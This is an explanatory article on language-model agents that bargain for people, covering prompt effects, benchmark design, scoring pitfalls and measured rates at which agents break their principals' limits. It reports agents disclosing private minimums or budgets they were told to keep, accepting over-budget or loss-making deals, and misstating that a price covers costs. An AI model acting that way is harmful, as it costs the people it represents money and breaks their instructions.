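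These results seem to conflict with *LLM Rationalis?*, in which time pressure hardly affected the price. GPT-4o-mini took part in both studies, so model size is unlikely to explain everything. The difference may come from how the prompts expressed time pressure. Liang and Xu put a number into the formula for each agent's profit, while the house negotiations gave the agents a situation to interpret. If that is the reason, "a deal next week is worth 5% less to me" would probably work better in a prompt than "I'm in no hurry."

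The format of the negotiation matters too. When Liang and Xu limited two GPT-5-mini agents to exchanging numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, so the sellers lost whatever advantage their messages had given them.

### Why Anthropic found so little

In Anthropic's two experiments, agents with aggressive or ruthless instructions did little or no better than the others. The results probably differ from those of Vaccaro and colleagues' competition mainly because the experiments varied different things. Every agent in the competition used the same model, so the model could not explain differences between them. Anthropic compared a large and a small model, but its instructions varied much less than the competition's prompts.

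Its participants also talked to Claude for a few minutes instead of writing their own prompts, and their answers became their agents' instructions. This probably removed much of the difference in skill that Imas and colleagues measured, since someone who writes poor prompts can still answer questions about an item such as a bicycle. If so, a good interview would be one way to reduce the inequality they warn about.

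Incentives also differed. The competition offered prizes, and the Camry negotiators earned more when their agents did. Anthropic's participants traded with colleagues, and its book exchange had no prices to bargain over.

The kind of instruction may matter most. NegoMate's prompt gave its agent a procedure, whereas telling an agent to be ruthless gives it an attitude. "The Art of the Deal" also had an attitude, and it did badly. Anthropic's results are therefore good evidence that telling a capable model to be tough achieves little, but weak evidence that the same is true of instructions in general.

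### Can a good prompt close the gap?

None of these experiments had a weak model with an excellent prompt bargain against a strong model with an ordinary one, which would directly test whether instructions can make up for a weaker model. Imas's slides on the Camry study report that better models made "not much of a difference." This may not mean that prompts matter more, because any advantage would have cancelled out if both sides' agents switched to the better model together.

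In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, every model had the same expert-written strategies, but the best model still came out ahead, so giving everyone good instructions didn't make the models equal. Good instructions may still help a principal with a weak model when the counterpart's prompt is vague, which is probably common.

Instructions that require preparation are likely to help older and smaller models most. GPT-4o-mini doesn't reason before it answers unless its prompt asks it to, so NegoMate's prompt added a step the model would otherwise have skipped. Many current models already reason before they answer, so the same prompt would probably help them less.

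A prompt also works only if the model follows it. In *LLM Rationalis?*, sellers run by small models were told to keep their minimum price private but often revealed it. A principal can reduce this risk by leaving the minimum out of the prompt, so that the agent doesn't have it to reveal. The agent instead gets a higher price to hold to and must send any lower offer back for approval, which slows the negotiation somewhat.

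## How should negotiation between agents be benchmarked?

A negotiation benchmark is a fixed set of bargaining tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that researchers can compare models under the same conditions. Its designer has to choose what the agents bargain over, who they bargain with, what each side knows and what counts as a deal. Several of these choices can change which model scores highest.

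### What the agents bargain over

With one item and one price, like the used chair, scoring is simple because the price divides a known surplus. But such a test can't show whether an agent finds terms that increase the total gain. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses a small test that can. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. A unit of A is worth 2 points to the first agent and 1 to the second, and the values are reversed for B. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, they get 400 points in total. If they split both goods in half, which looks fair, they get 300, or 75% of the maximum. When two small Llama models bargained over versions of this task without a set procedure, their deals averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum, roughly the same as splitting everything in half.

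The drawback of having several issues is that the designer has to assign points to every term. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *PieArena* is based on business-school cases, acknowledge that people often find it hard to state such values and that adding up points for each issue doesn't capture some preferences.

Designers also choose between invented and real goods. Invented goods have exact limits but may have unrealistic price ranges. Real products have realistic prices, but someone has to make up the sellers' minimums, as GPT-4o did in the simulated consumer sales. Bergemann and colleagues drew each seller's minimum at random between 60% and 90% of the lowest price on record. For 1,402 of their 2,332 products, they had only an asking price and assumed the lowest price was half of it.

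Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, which introduces *TERMS-Bench*, tested eleven models on both invented price ranges and 831 Amazon products. The models ranked almost identically in the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. However, the stronger models tended to do better with the Amazon products than with the invented price ranges, and the weaker ones worse. Invented price ranges therefore seem good enough for ranking models, but they may understate the differences between them.

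### Who the opponent is

The simplest opponent to use is a copy of the same model. Self-play can show how much value two agents create together, but, as with Liang and Xu's supply contracts, it is a poor way to find the better negotiator. In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 averaged 47% of the surplus and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 35% when each bought from the same five sellers. When each bought from a copy of itself, o3 got 32% and DeepSeek-V3 got 48%. o3 did badly in self-play because its copy was the toughest seller of the five.

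Cross-play avoids this mistake, but the result depends on which models take part. As a buyer, o3 got 62% of the surplus from DeepSeek-V3, almost twice its share against itself, so a tournament with more weak sellers would have given it a higher average. Cross-play also requires many negotiations, because the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models. Five models bargaining over 600 products in every pairing required 15,000 negotiations.

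A scripted counterpart, a program that follows fixed rules, treats every agent alike, and the researchers know the worst deal it will accept and why it made each offer. But it is only as realistic as its rules. Human opponents are the most relevant test for an agent that will deal with people, though they are slow and costly to recruit. PieArena has more than 25,000 negotiations between models and 167 that involved people.

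### Roles, information and impossible deals

One role often has an advantage, so a fair benchmark has every model play both. In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, the seller always named the first price, and sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and second in both roles, but DeepSeek-V3 ranked third of five as a buyer and last as a seller. Going first can help too, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also had each model open half of its negotiations.

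The skill a benchmark tests depends on what each side knows. If both sides know each other's limits, dividing the surplus takes little more than arithmetic and firmness. If the limits are private, an agent also has to work out from offers and messages how far the other side will go. Public information helps with this. Bergemann and colleagues, for example, let their agents look up past prices. But if the scenario's description makes each party's wishes obvious, the agents may not need to negotiate at all.

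A benchmark should include some negotiations with no possible deal, like those at the lowest budget in the simulated consumer sales. Otherwise an agent never faces a case where it should refuse. A third of the products that Bergemann and colleagues used had no possible deal, as did a third of the negotiations in TERMS-Bench. The results also depend on the opponent. When no deal was possible, GPT-4.1 as a seller went below its minimum in an average of 2.3% of negotiations, but in 11.5% when the buyer was o3.

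PieArena uses impossible deals to select models. Its developers started with 326 models and, after some practical filters, kept only those that reliably walked away from an impossible deal and could complete a possible one. The final set, including some later additions, had 13 models. This selection makes the ranking cleaner, but it means the ranking can't show how many of the models people use fail to walk away from impossible deals.

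### Who decides that a deal was struck

When agents bargain in free conversation, a benchmark needs a way to tell whether they agreed. A language model can read the chat, as GPT-4o did in the simulated sales, or a program can search it for particular words.

Albayaydh and Zhao took the second approach. Their first program counted agreements in 70% of 30 negotiations for the smaller Llama model, against 93% for the larger one. They then corrected the program and ran the smaller model again, and its rate was 90%. When they read the three remaining failures, they found that two were clear agreements. In one, the agent had confirmed the split without writing "ACCEPT", and in the other it had written the word on the wrong line. Counting these brought the rate to about 97%, slightly above the larger model's original figure. Some of the change may be chance, because the correction came with a new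 run, and Albayaydh and Zhao don't report reading the larger model's failures in the same way. Still, the difference between the original figures would mostly have reflected how the two models phrase an acceptance.

Formal commands for making and accepting offers remove the ambiguity, but they also test whether a model can follow a format. In PieArena, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid final contract in only 68% of cases, and it often failed because it added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer. PieArena reports this figure separately, which is sensible because its importance depends on how the model is used. An ordering system might reject a contract over an added explanation that a person would hardly notice.

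### Why one number misleads

Suppose the surplus is $40, as with the chair. An agreeable agent closes 95% of its deals and keeps 30% of the surplus in each, so it earns an average of 0.95 × 0.30 × $40 = $11.40 per negotiation. A tough agent closes 60% of its deals but keeps 55% of the surplus, so it earns an average of 0.60 × 0.55 × $40 = $13.20. Someone who looks only at the deal rate would choose the agreeable agent and earn less.

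Changing the opponents can reverse the ranking. If the tough agent meets firmer counterparts and closes only 45% of its deals, it earns $9.90, less than the agreeable agent. With a 55% share, it has to close about 52% of its deals to come out ahead.

Most benchmarks also treat a failed negotiation as final, as Vaccaro and colleagues' competition did, and this favors agreeable agents. If both agents could try one more counterpart after a failure, the agreeable agent would earn $11.97 and the tough one $18.48. Even with a deal rate of 45%, the tough agent would earn $15.35. Most benchmarks also ignore time, even though in Liang and Xu's comparison of deals with a calculated equilibrium, the deals lost much of their value once delay was penalized.

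Percentages can also hide how much money was at stake. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent runs a business over a long period and chooses which suppliers to approach. Nearly all of its honest negotiations end in a deal, so the main score is the share of the bargaining range that the agent wins in each negotiation. An agent that wins $4 of a possible $5 on each of 10 units scores 80% and earns $40, while one that wins $50 of a possible $100 on each of 1,000 units scores 50% and earns $50,000. *E-Commerce Bench* therefore warns against comparing two models on this score unless their bargaining ranges are similar.

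### Comparing an agent with the best possible play

TERMS-Bench separates these measures more thoroughly than the other benchmarks. The evaluated model negotiates one price, as buyer or seller, against a scripted counterpart for up to ten rounds. The counterpart's hidden type consists of its limit, its urgency and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The model knows only its own limit and has to infer the counterpart's type.

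The script never accepts a price worse than its limit. Otherwise, it is more likely to accept when the offer is good, its urgency is high or the deadline is close. If it doesn't accept, it usually moves part of the way from its last offer towards its limit. For example, if the chair's seller has a minimum of $30, has just asked for $65 and concedes 20% of the remaining distance, the next price is 65 − 0.2 × 35 = $58, plus or minus a random amount. A conciliatory or urgent seller concedes a larger fraction. GPT-5.2 puts the move into words but cannot change the price.

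The script has six versions. Four vary both how strongly the counterpart reacts to the model's behavior and whether the tone of its messages reveals its stance. The other two have noisy prices and hostile behavior. Each model played 1,800 negotiations, and all models faced the same sequence of hidden types. The table shows six of the sixteen agents that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Agent | Deal rate when a deal is possible | Share of surplus per deal | Share of surplus, counting failures | Error in beliefs | Serious rule violations |
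|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 | 1.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 0.212 | 1.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.247 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Fixed rule, conceding 30% each time | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | none | 0% |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third. ByteDance's Doubao had the highest deal rate but took less of the surplus than every other model except GPT-4o-mini. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 got better terms per deal than Claude Opus 4.6 but lost slightly more deals, so their overall results were too close to separate. GPT-4o-mini earned less than half as much as a one-line coded rule.

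During the bargaining, each model had to report its estimates of the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. The belief score measures how accurate those estimates were. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates but earned only a middling share. None of the leading models' estimates improved over ten rounds.

Twelve of the 13 language models made no false agreements in their 600 impossible negotiations, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus made one. But the script never goes past its own limit, so a model makes a false agreement only if it goes past its limit by more than the whole gap between the two limits. GLM-5.1 offered prices beyond its limit in some impossible negotiations, but not far enough for the script to accept. The rule violations column is therefore a better guide to whether a model respects its principal's limits.

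Since the designers wrote the script, they could also calculate a nearly optimal policy for playing against it by working backwards from the last round and choosing the move with the highest expected gain at every point. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76% as much as this policy, and GPT-4o-mini earned 22%.

One study reran each model with more information to find out why it fell short of the reference policy. In one run the model received the exact probability of each hidden type, given what had happened so far, and in another it was told the type. If the probabilities close the gap, the model was bad at inference. If only knowing the type closes it, the model struggled to act under uncertainty. Any gap that remains means the model couldn't use the information. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the probabilities, but it earned more than the reference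 policy once it knew the type, so that policy is an approximation and not a strict ceiling.

The script also isolated the effect of tone. Every model earned 1 to 6 percentage points less when the counterpart's messages honestly signalled its stance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. This effect would have been hard to detect in an experiment with two live models, because the tone and the offers would have changed together.

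The approach is limited because the agents negotiate only a price, and nobody has shown that the script behaves like a real buyer or seller. The developers name studies with people and negotiations over several issues as the next steps.

### Ranking models, and comparing them with students

Most rankings of this kind count wins and losses, as chess ratings do. That throws away information, because a seller who gets $51 for the chair and one who gets $69 have both beaten the even split. PieArena uses the difference between the two sides' shares of the surplus. At $55 the seller has 62.5% and the buyer 37.5%, so the difference is 0.25. The developers then fit a statistical model in which

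expected difference = g(skill of A − skill of B + effect of speaking first + effect of the role in that scenario).

Here g is an S-shaped function that limits how large the predicted difference can get. The method fits all negotiations at once, so the order of the games doesn't affect the ranking, unlike with chess-style ratings. It also gives a margin of error for each skill estimate. Its main weakness is that it uses the same role effect for every model. A model that buys well and sells badly, as Qwen3-Max did in Liang and Xu's experiment, would get an average score that doesn't reflect its performance in either role.

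PieArena's results also show that the software around a model can change its rank. In a second version, each agent had extra steps for tracking what the other side wanted and planning the next move. When two copies of xAI's Grok-3 negotiated a multi-issue job offer, these steps raised their joint gain from 0.854 to 0.962 on a normalized scale. GPT-5's rose only from 0.960 to 0.970. Pairs of business students averaged 0.874 on the same case.

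Students who had just finished a negotiation course also bargained directly with GPT-5. In a property sale where price was the only issue, GPT-5 got an average of 60.3% of the surplus across 68 completed deals. PieArena presents this as a win for the model, but GPT-5 was always the buyer, and students did not play this case against one another, so some of the advantage could come from the buyer's role. The average also leaves out the few negotiations that ended without a deal.

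Their second comparison, a job offer with seven issues, has a better design because students played both roles. The students got 53.8% of the surplus, which was not significantly different from GPT-5's result (p = 0.27), but with only 40 negotiations, this is weak evidence that the two are equal. The students had also just been coached on this type of case, while GPT-5 had the extra planning steps. The two studies support the claim that GPT-5 can compete with trained students, which is narrower than the developers' claim of "AGI-level performance".

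### Scoring by what people prefer

A buyer may care about more than the price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark AGORABENCH, which has nine market settings, including monopolies, payment by installments and sellers who may lie. Its score for buyers, MERIT, is a weighted sum of three parts. The first is the buyer's share of the surplus. The second is how far the price fell from the seller's opening price, as a fraction of the gap between that opening price and the seller's cost. The third is how similar the purchase is to what the buyer wanted, which a program estimates from the item descriptions.

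To set the weights, the researchers showed 180 online workers pairs of negotiations and asked which was better. The fitted weights are 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10. Suppose the seller opens at $80 and sells the chair for $50, and the chair is exactly what the buyer wanted. The score is 1.01 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.6 + 1.10 × 1, or about 2.13. A chair with a similarity of 0.8 would have to cost about $5 less to score the same.

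MERIT predicted the workers' choices better than profit alone, giving the higher score to the negotiation they preferred with probability 0.80, against 0.68 for profit. Most of the improvement probably comes from the similarity part. For a single item with fixed limits and a fixed opening price, the other two parts both rise steadily as the price falls, so they rank deals in the same order as profit.

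Because of the second part, the buyer's score would be 0.10 higher if the seller had opened at $100 and still sold the chair for $50, although the buyer would have paid the same. People may well feel better about such a deal, but a principal who cares about money shouldn't. The workers were also judging other people's purchases. MERIT is therefore useful for checking whether an agent buys what its principal wants, but less useful for measuring what it earns.

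The choice of score changes how the models compare. GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator in the simulated consumer sales, averaged 1.26 across the nine settings, about the same as GPT-4o's 1.25.

### Training a weaker model on the score

When a benchmark is also used for training, any flaw in its scoring trains the model to behave badly. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate.

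In the second stage, the models learned by trial and error while bargaining against GPT-4.1. The software ran each negotiation eight times with the same item and limits, and reinforced whatever earned more than the average of the eight runs. The deal rate recovered, but the models lost some of the surplus they had gained.

Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a deal the agent should not have accepted. They recommend an explicit penalty for breaking a limit and more varied opponents. A single combined score would have shown a modest change at each stage, and they could easily have missed that the second stage undid part of the first.

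### Equal scores, different behavior

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, language models bargained more cautiously than people but gained a similar total. Qian, Zhu and colleagues had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Everyone started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth $0.50 to all players, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colors. Players alternated proposing swaps over nine turns. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of statistical agents written for this game.

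With three colors, people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. But people mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, while the models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. The models' offers usually succeeded, so they committed their chips early. A player who gives up nine red chips on the first turn may not have enough left for a better swap on the second.

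The total also doesn't show who gained. GPT-4o traded only with copies of itself, so whatever one agent gave away, another received. Giving away as much to a tougher trader could transfer most of the gain to the other side. The researchers did not mix models within a group, so the size of that loss is unknown.

### A benchmark that did not need negotiation

In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues published a benchmark in which six agents negotiate over a building project with five issues. The lead agent proposes the final deal, which succeeds if at least five parties, including the two with a veto, reach their minimum scores. Two groups at the University of Amsterdam later tried to reproduce it.

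García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested whether the agents needed to talk. They gave the lead agent the rules and let it propose a deal alone. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in nine of ten runs, compared with eight of ten when six agents negotiated. The lead agent could infer what the parties wanted from the scenario. For example, one party was called the "Environmental League" and would presumably oppose permanent ecological damage. The other agents also had little power, since the software voted for them automatically according to their scores.

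*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports problems in the benchmark's code. When a model left out a formatting tag, the software showed the model's private notes to the other agents, which accounted for most of the apparent leaks of confidential information. The scoring script also lowered the lead agent's minimum by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and if that agent's last proposal was unreadable, the script counted an earlier one as final. Both scoring errors could raise the success rate. Models also performed inconsistently across the five games, so the researchers concluded that the benchmark does not support a clear ranking of models.

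Neither group retested the original GPT-4 results, and García and colleagues' ten runs per model are too few to separate 80% from 70%. Parts of the benchmark held up, since larger models generally did better than small ones and agents told to be greedy or disruptive harmed the group. But its score seems to measure how well a model guesses a compromise and follows a format. García and colleagues recommend that a negotiation benchmark include a test without communication, which agents that communicate should clearly beat.

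### A checklist for reading a result

- Find out whom the model bargained with. Self-play can't show which of two models is the better negotiator, and an average over opponents applies only to similar opponents.
- Check that every model played both roles and that the researchers varied who opened. If they didn't, the result may describe the role.
- Look for the deal rate and the share of surplus per deal, then multiply them. If the published average leaves out failed negotiations, it flatters tough agents.
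- See whether the test included impossible deals, and whether the opponent put any pressure on the model to accept them.
- Look at how the researchers recognized a deal, and whether anyone read a sample of the conversations that counted as failures.
- Compare the score with a simple baseline, such as a fixed concession rule or an agent that can't communicate.
- Compare the gap between two models with the number of negotiations behind it. One run in ten is a difference of 10 percentage points.
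- Check the age of the models. AGORABENCH and the chip-trading study used models from 2024 or earlier, Bergemann and colleagues used models from the first half of 2025, and TERMS-Bench used models that were current in spring 2026. A ranking of particular models goes out of date within months, but a weakness that appears in every generation, such as conceding too much to a friendly counterpart, is worth testing for in the next one.

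## How often do agents close deals they should refuse, and what do small rates add up to?

An agent that bargains for someone should refuse any deal that leaves its principal worse off, such as a purchase over budget or a sale below cost. Published failure rates range from zero to 36%, and they depend on the test as much as on the model. The highest come from old or small models, and many come from negotiations in which no acceptable deal existed. Even a rate of 0.5%, too low for most benchmarks to detect, adds up over a household's purchases. For a whole market, it also matters whether the failures are spread over time or happen all at once.

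### Five failures in simulated purchases

Zhu and colleagues simulated consumer sales and measured two kinds of constraint violation, which are deals that break the limits a principal has set. In one, a buyer's agent pays more than its budget, and in the other, a seller's agent sells for less than the product's cost.

| Model | Over budget, as buyer | Below cost, as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
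| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Each percentage is a share of the roughly 2,250 negotiations that the model attempted in that role, including those that ended without a deal. GPT-4o-mini's 0.36% is about 8 purchases over budget, and Qwen2.5-7B's 11.76% is about 265.

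GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models broke their limits most often. Among the other six, the rates don't follow bargaining strength. o3 and o4-mini got some of the best prices, but as buyers they went over budget more than five times as often as DeepSeek-V3. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between negotiating score and a combined index of failures, so better negotiators tended to fail less. But they compared only six models, and a correlation that strong would appear by chance about one time in seven. GLM-5.1 was an exception in *TERMS-Bench*, bargaining hard but sometimes breaking its own limit.

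An agent can also fail its principal while staying within budget. Some buyers' agents paid more than the list price, mostly when their budget was 120% of it. With that budget, an agent buying a Camry listed at $26,995 had $32,394 to spend and could overpay by up to $5,399. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models overpaid to some degree, and the other five models did not. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues read, sellers often asked for the budget early, buyers disclosed it, and the sellers then aimed their offers at that number. The researchers write that they had told buyers not to reveal the budget unless necessary. That instruction is in the shortened prompt in the paper's main text, but the full prompt in the appendix forbids only revealing "internal thoughts or strategy", so the agents may have had a weaker instruction.

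Other agents kept haggling up to the 30-round limit without an agreement or a rejection, which Zhu and colleagues counted as a deadlock. Most deadlocks involved weak buyers with small budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum. The principal loses time and pays for the computing, but loses no money on the deal. If the budget is below the seller's cost, the agent is right not to make a deal, and its only mistake is using all 30 rounds.

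Buyers with large budgets tended to accept as soon as the price fell below their budget, which helps explain why discounts shrank by nearly nine points as budgets grew. Part of that gap comes from the design, though. A Camry buyer whose budget is midway between list price and cost needs a 10% discount to buy at all, while a buyer with the full list price needs none. Comparing the two largest budgets would be fairer, since both allow any price up to the list price. In practice, if an agent takes its budget from its owner's account balance, owners with more money might pay more for the same product.

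### What the percentages are percentages of

The rates for broken limits are averages over five budgets, so they depend on which budgets the researchers chose. No buyer's agent overspent with the two largest budgets, so the overspending rates for the other three must average 10.4% for GPT-3.5 and 19.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. This may be why the paper's text puts both models above 10%, although its table gives GPT-3.5 only 6.25%.

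The smallest budget is 80% of the seller's cost, so every possible deal breaks at least one limit. The Camry buyer, for example, has $17,277 for a car that cost the seller $21,596. A sale at $22,000 breaks the buyer's limit, a sale at $17,000 breaks the seller's, and a sale at $19,000 breaks both and counts in both columns of the table. A fifth of the negotiations had this budget. The published rates are therefore stress-test results, not forecasts for ordinary shopping, where few people ask an agent to buy a car for less than the dealer paid.

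o4-mini's results as a seller show how much the mix of budgets matters. It sold below cost only to buyers with the smallest budget, so its 0.31% overall is about 1.6% of those negotiations and zero elsewhere. If one shopper in 50 had such a budget, instead of one in five, the overall rate would be about 0.03%. The same adjustment would not rescue Qwen2.5-7B. It sold below cost in almost 18.5% of negotiations at the smallest budget, but its overall rate of 7.91% implies an average of about 5.3% at the other four, and three of those left room for a profit.

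A rate based on all attempts also makes an agent that rarely closes deals look safer, since it has fewer chances to accept a bad one. GPT-4o-mini sold below cost in 1.79% of its attempts as a seller. At the deal rate of about 37% in Gilbert + Tobin's summary, that is nearly 5% of its completed sales.

Bergemann and colleagues found lower rates for buyers, using some of the same models. Every model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations when an acceptable deal existed, and buyers did so in at most 0.40% when none existed. In the consumer sales, o3 and GPT-4.1 had gone over budget in 2.73% and 2.18% of all their attempts as buyers, including the easy ones. One likely reason for the difference is Bergemann and colleagues' prompt, which required each agent to identify the offer, recall its limit and then calculate the gain before every decision.

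The other likely reason is measurement, since the consumer sales relied on GPT-4o's reading of the chat instead of formal commands. If a buyer wrote "I'll take it for $17,000" while the seller was still asking for $21,600, and GPT-4o read this as acceptance, the software would record a purchase at $21,600, far over budget. Such errors could explain part of a 2% rate, but they are unlikely to explain a 12% rate.

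### Losing money when a good deal was available

In the supply-contract negotiations that Liang and Xu ran, the two firms always had at least $961 of profit to share, so neither had to accept a loss, and every agent had been told to reject one. Even so, 19.2% of the agreements between baseline models left one side with a negative expected profit. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for flagships. These rates count only completed agreements between copies of the same model. Of the 2,136 such agreements, 138 were loss-making.

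The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only one of the three baseline models that reasons before it answers. Size also seems to matter. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, whose models all reason, the rate fell from 5.4% for the 14-billion-parameter version to 1.7% for the 32-billion-parameter version and zero for the much larger Qwen3-Max.

Most of the failures were arithmetic mistakes that the agents did not check. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. One buyer that knew demand was low offered $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left a small profit. But selling all 40 units at $60 would bring in only $2,400, and demand would sometimes fall short, so the expected revenue was $2,160.63 and the expected loss $239.37. In the other 29 cases, the seller charged less than the goods cost to make.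 One seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

Buyers probably failed more often because their calculation was harder. A seller only has to multiply the quantity by $30, while a buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell. More room for error also reduced failures. When Liang and Xu raised the retail price from $60 to $120, GPT-4o-mini's failure rate fell from 36.2% to 11.8%.

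A deal can lose money for one firm without reducing the two firms' combined profit. In the buyer's $2,400 deal, the firms together still earned the full $961, but the seller made $1,200 and the buyer lost $239.

GPT-4o-mini's failure rate depended heavily on the task. It agreed to no impossible deals in 600 attempts in *TERMS-Bench* and went over budget in 0.36% of its attempts in the consumer sales, but 36.2% of its supply-contract agreements were loss-making. In *TERMS-Bench* it only had to compare a price with one number in its prompt, while in the supply contracts it had to work out for itself whether it was losing money. For a new task, it is therefore useful to ask how hard it is for the agent to tell that a deal is bad.

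In ordinary shopping, the difficulty may come from the merchant's website. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that keeps the agent's task the same and varies the merchant, opens with an agent asked to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The agent reads the whole rate page and still can't tell whether the final charge will fit the budget. If it books, it may overspend without having made an arithmetic mistake, and a later dispute may depend on what the page had shown it.

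Newer models do better on simple limits, but a score of zero doesn't rule out a small failure rate. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would still get through 600 tests without a failure about 5% of the time. Most models had no failures in the 600 impossible negotiations in *TERMS-Bench*, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 0.5%. The flagships' 0.0% in the supply contracts is based on 720 agreements. When flagships from different companies bargained with one another, 3 of 1,440 agreements were loss-making, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. To show that a rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 negotiations without a failure.

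### From one purchase to a million

Suppose an agent fails in 0.5% of purchases, and the failures are independent. The chance that 200 purchases all go well is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so a household that delegates 200 purchases has about a 63% chance of at least one failure. Such households would average one failure each, and about 26% would have two or more.

| Failure rate per purchase | Chance of at least one failure in 200 purchases | Expected failures in a million deals |
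|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.5% | 500 |
| 0.5% | 63% | 5,000 |
| 2% | 98% | 20,000 |

The total loss depends on the size of each failure, which the published rates don't measure. A purchase $1 over budget counts the same as one $5,000 over. If the average failure cost $20, the 5,000 failures in a million deals would cost $100,000, or 10 cents per deal. A shop would treat that as an ordinary cost, like returned goods. But at GPT-4o-mini's 36.2% rate in the supply contracts, and with losses like the buyer's $239, the average cost would be about $87 per contract, too much for any firm to ignore.

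### What a simple check would stop

Ordinary software can enforce limits that a model might break. A few lines of code can calculate that 45 units at $30 come to $1,350 and reject a payment of $900. Liang and Xu left such safeguards out to see how the models behave without them, and they conclude that agents as unreliable as the baseline models need an automated check on both sides' profits. A payment limit would stop most purchases over budget, a cap at the list price would stop the overpayments, and a limit on rounds would end a deadlock. If checks caught nine failures in ten, a rate of 0.5% would fall to 0.05%, and the household's chance of at least one failure would fall from 63% to 9.5%.

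This is a good reply to the highest failure rates, which mostly involve a number that software could compare with another number. But a check only blocks the bad deal, and the agent still has to find a better one. In the $2,400 case, any payment between $1,200 and $2,160 for the same 40 units would have given both firms a profit, so ending the talks there would have cost them a combined $961. A payment limit also has to apply to the total charge. If the resort collects part of its charge on arrival, a limit on the booking payment won't catch it.

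Checks also let through deals that are within the limits but still poor. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) describes a test purchase in which the buyer's agent could spend up to $140, needed at least 12 months of warranty, and had to prefer quality among the products that qualified. Two products qualified, one that cost $91 with a quality score of 82 and one that cost $108 with a score of 96. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the $91 product. The platform accepted the order because it met both hard limits, although the instructions called for the $108 product.

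A somewhat worse price also passes every check. In the consumer sales, buyers with a weak agent paid about 2% more than buyers with a strong one, which comes to $200 for a household that makes 200 purchases at an average of $50. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the same household would expect one failure, and it would have to cost $200, four times the average purchase, to match that loss. Unless failures are severe, a weak agent's slightly worse prices probably cost a household more than its occasional bad deals, though the 2% figure comes from older models.

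### When failures come together

So far, the calculations have treated failures as independent. To see what changes when they aren't, count each deal as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that a deal fails. The result of one deal then has a variance, a measure of how much it varies, of p(1 − p). For N deals, the variance of the total is the sum of N such variances plus a term for every pairing of one deal with another, and there are N(N − 1) of those. If r is the correlation between the results of any two deals, each of these terms is r·p(1 − p). Adding everything up gives

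variance = N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)r].

When r is 0, knowing that one deal failed doesn't help predict whether another will, and when r is 1, either every deal fails or none does. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance.

With a million deals, a failure rate of 0.5% and no correlation, the variance is 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.995 = 4,975 and the spread is about 71, so the number of failures would nearly always be within 150 of the expected 5,000. With r = 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 10,001 instead of 1, so the spread is 100 times as large, about 7,050, which is more than the expected number of failures.

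A correlation of 0.01 is nearly negligible between any two particular deals. If one fails, the chance that the other fails rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. The correlation matters in a market because a million deals make about a trillion pairs, counting each pair in both orders, and the small effects add up instead of cancelling out.

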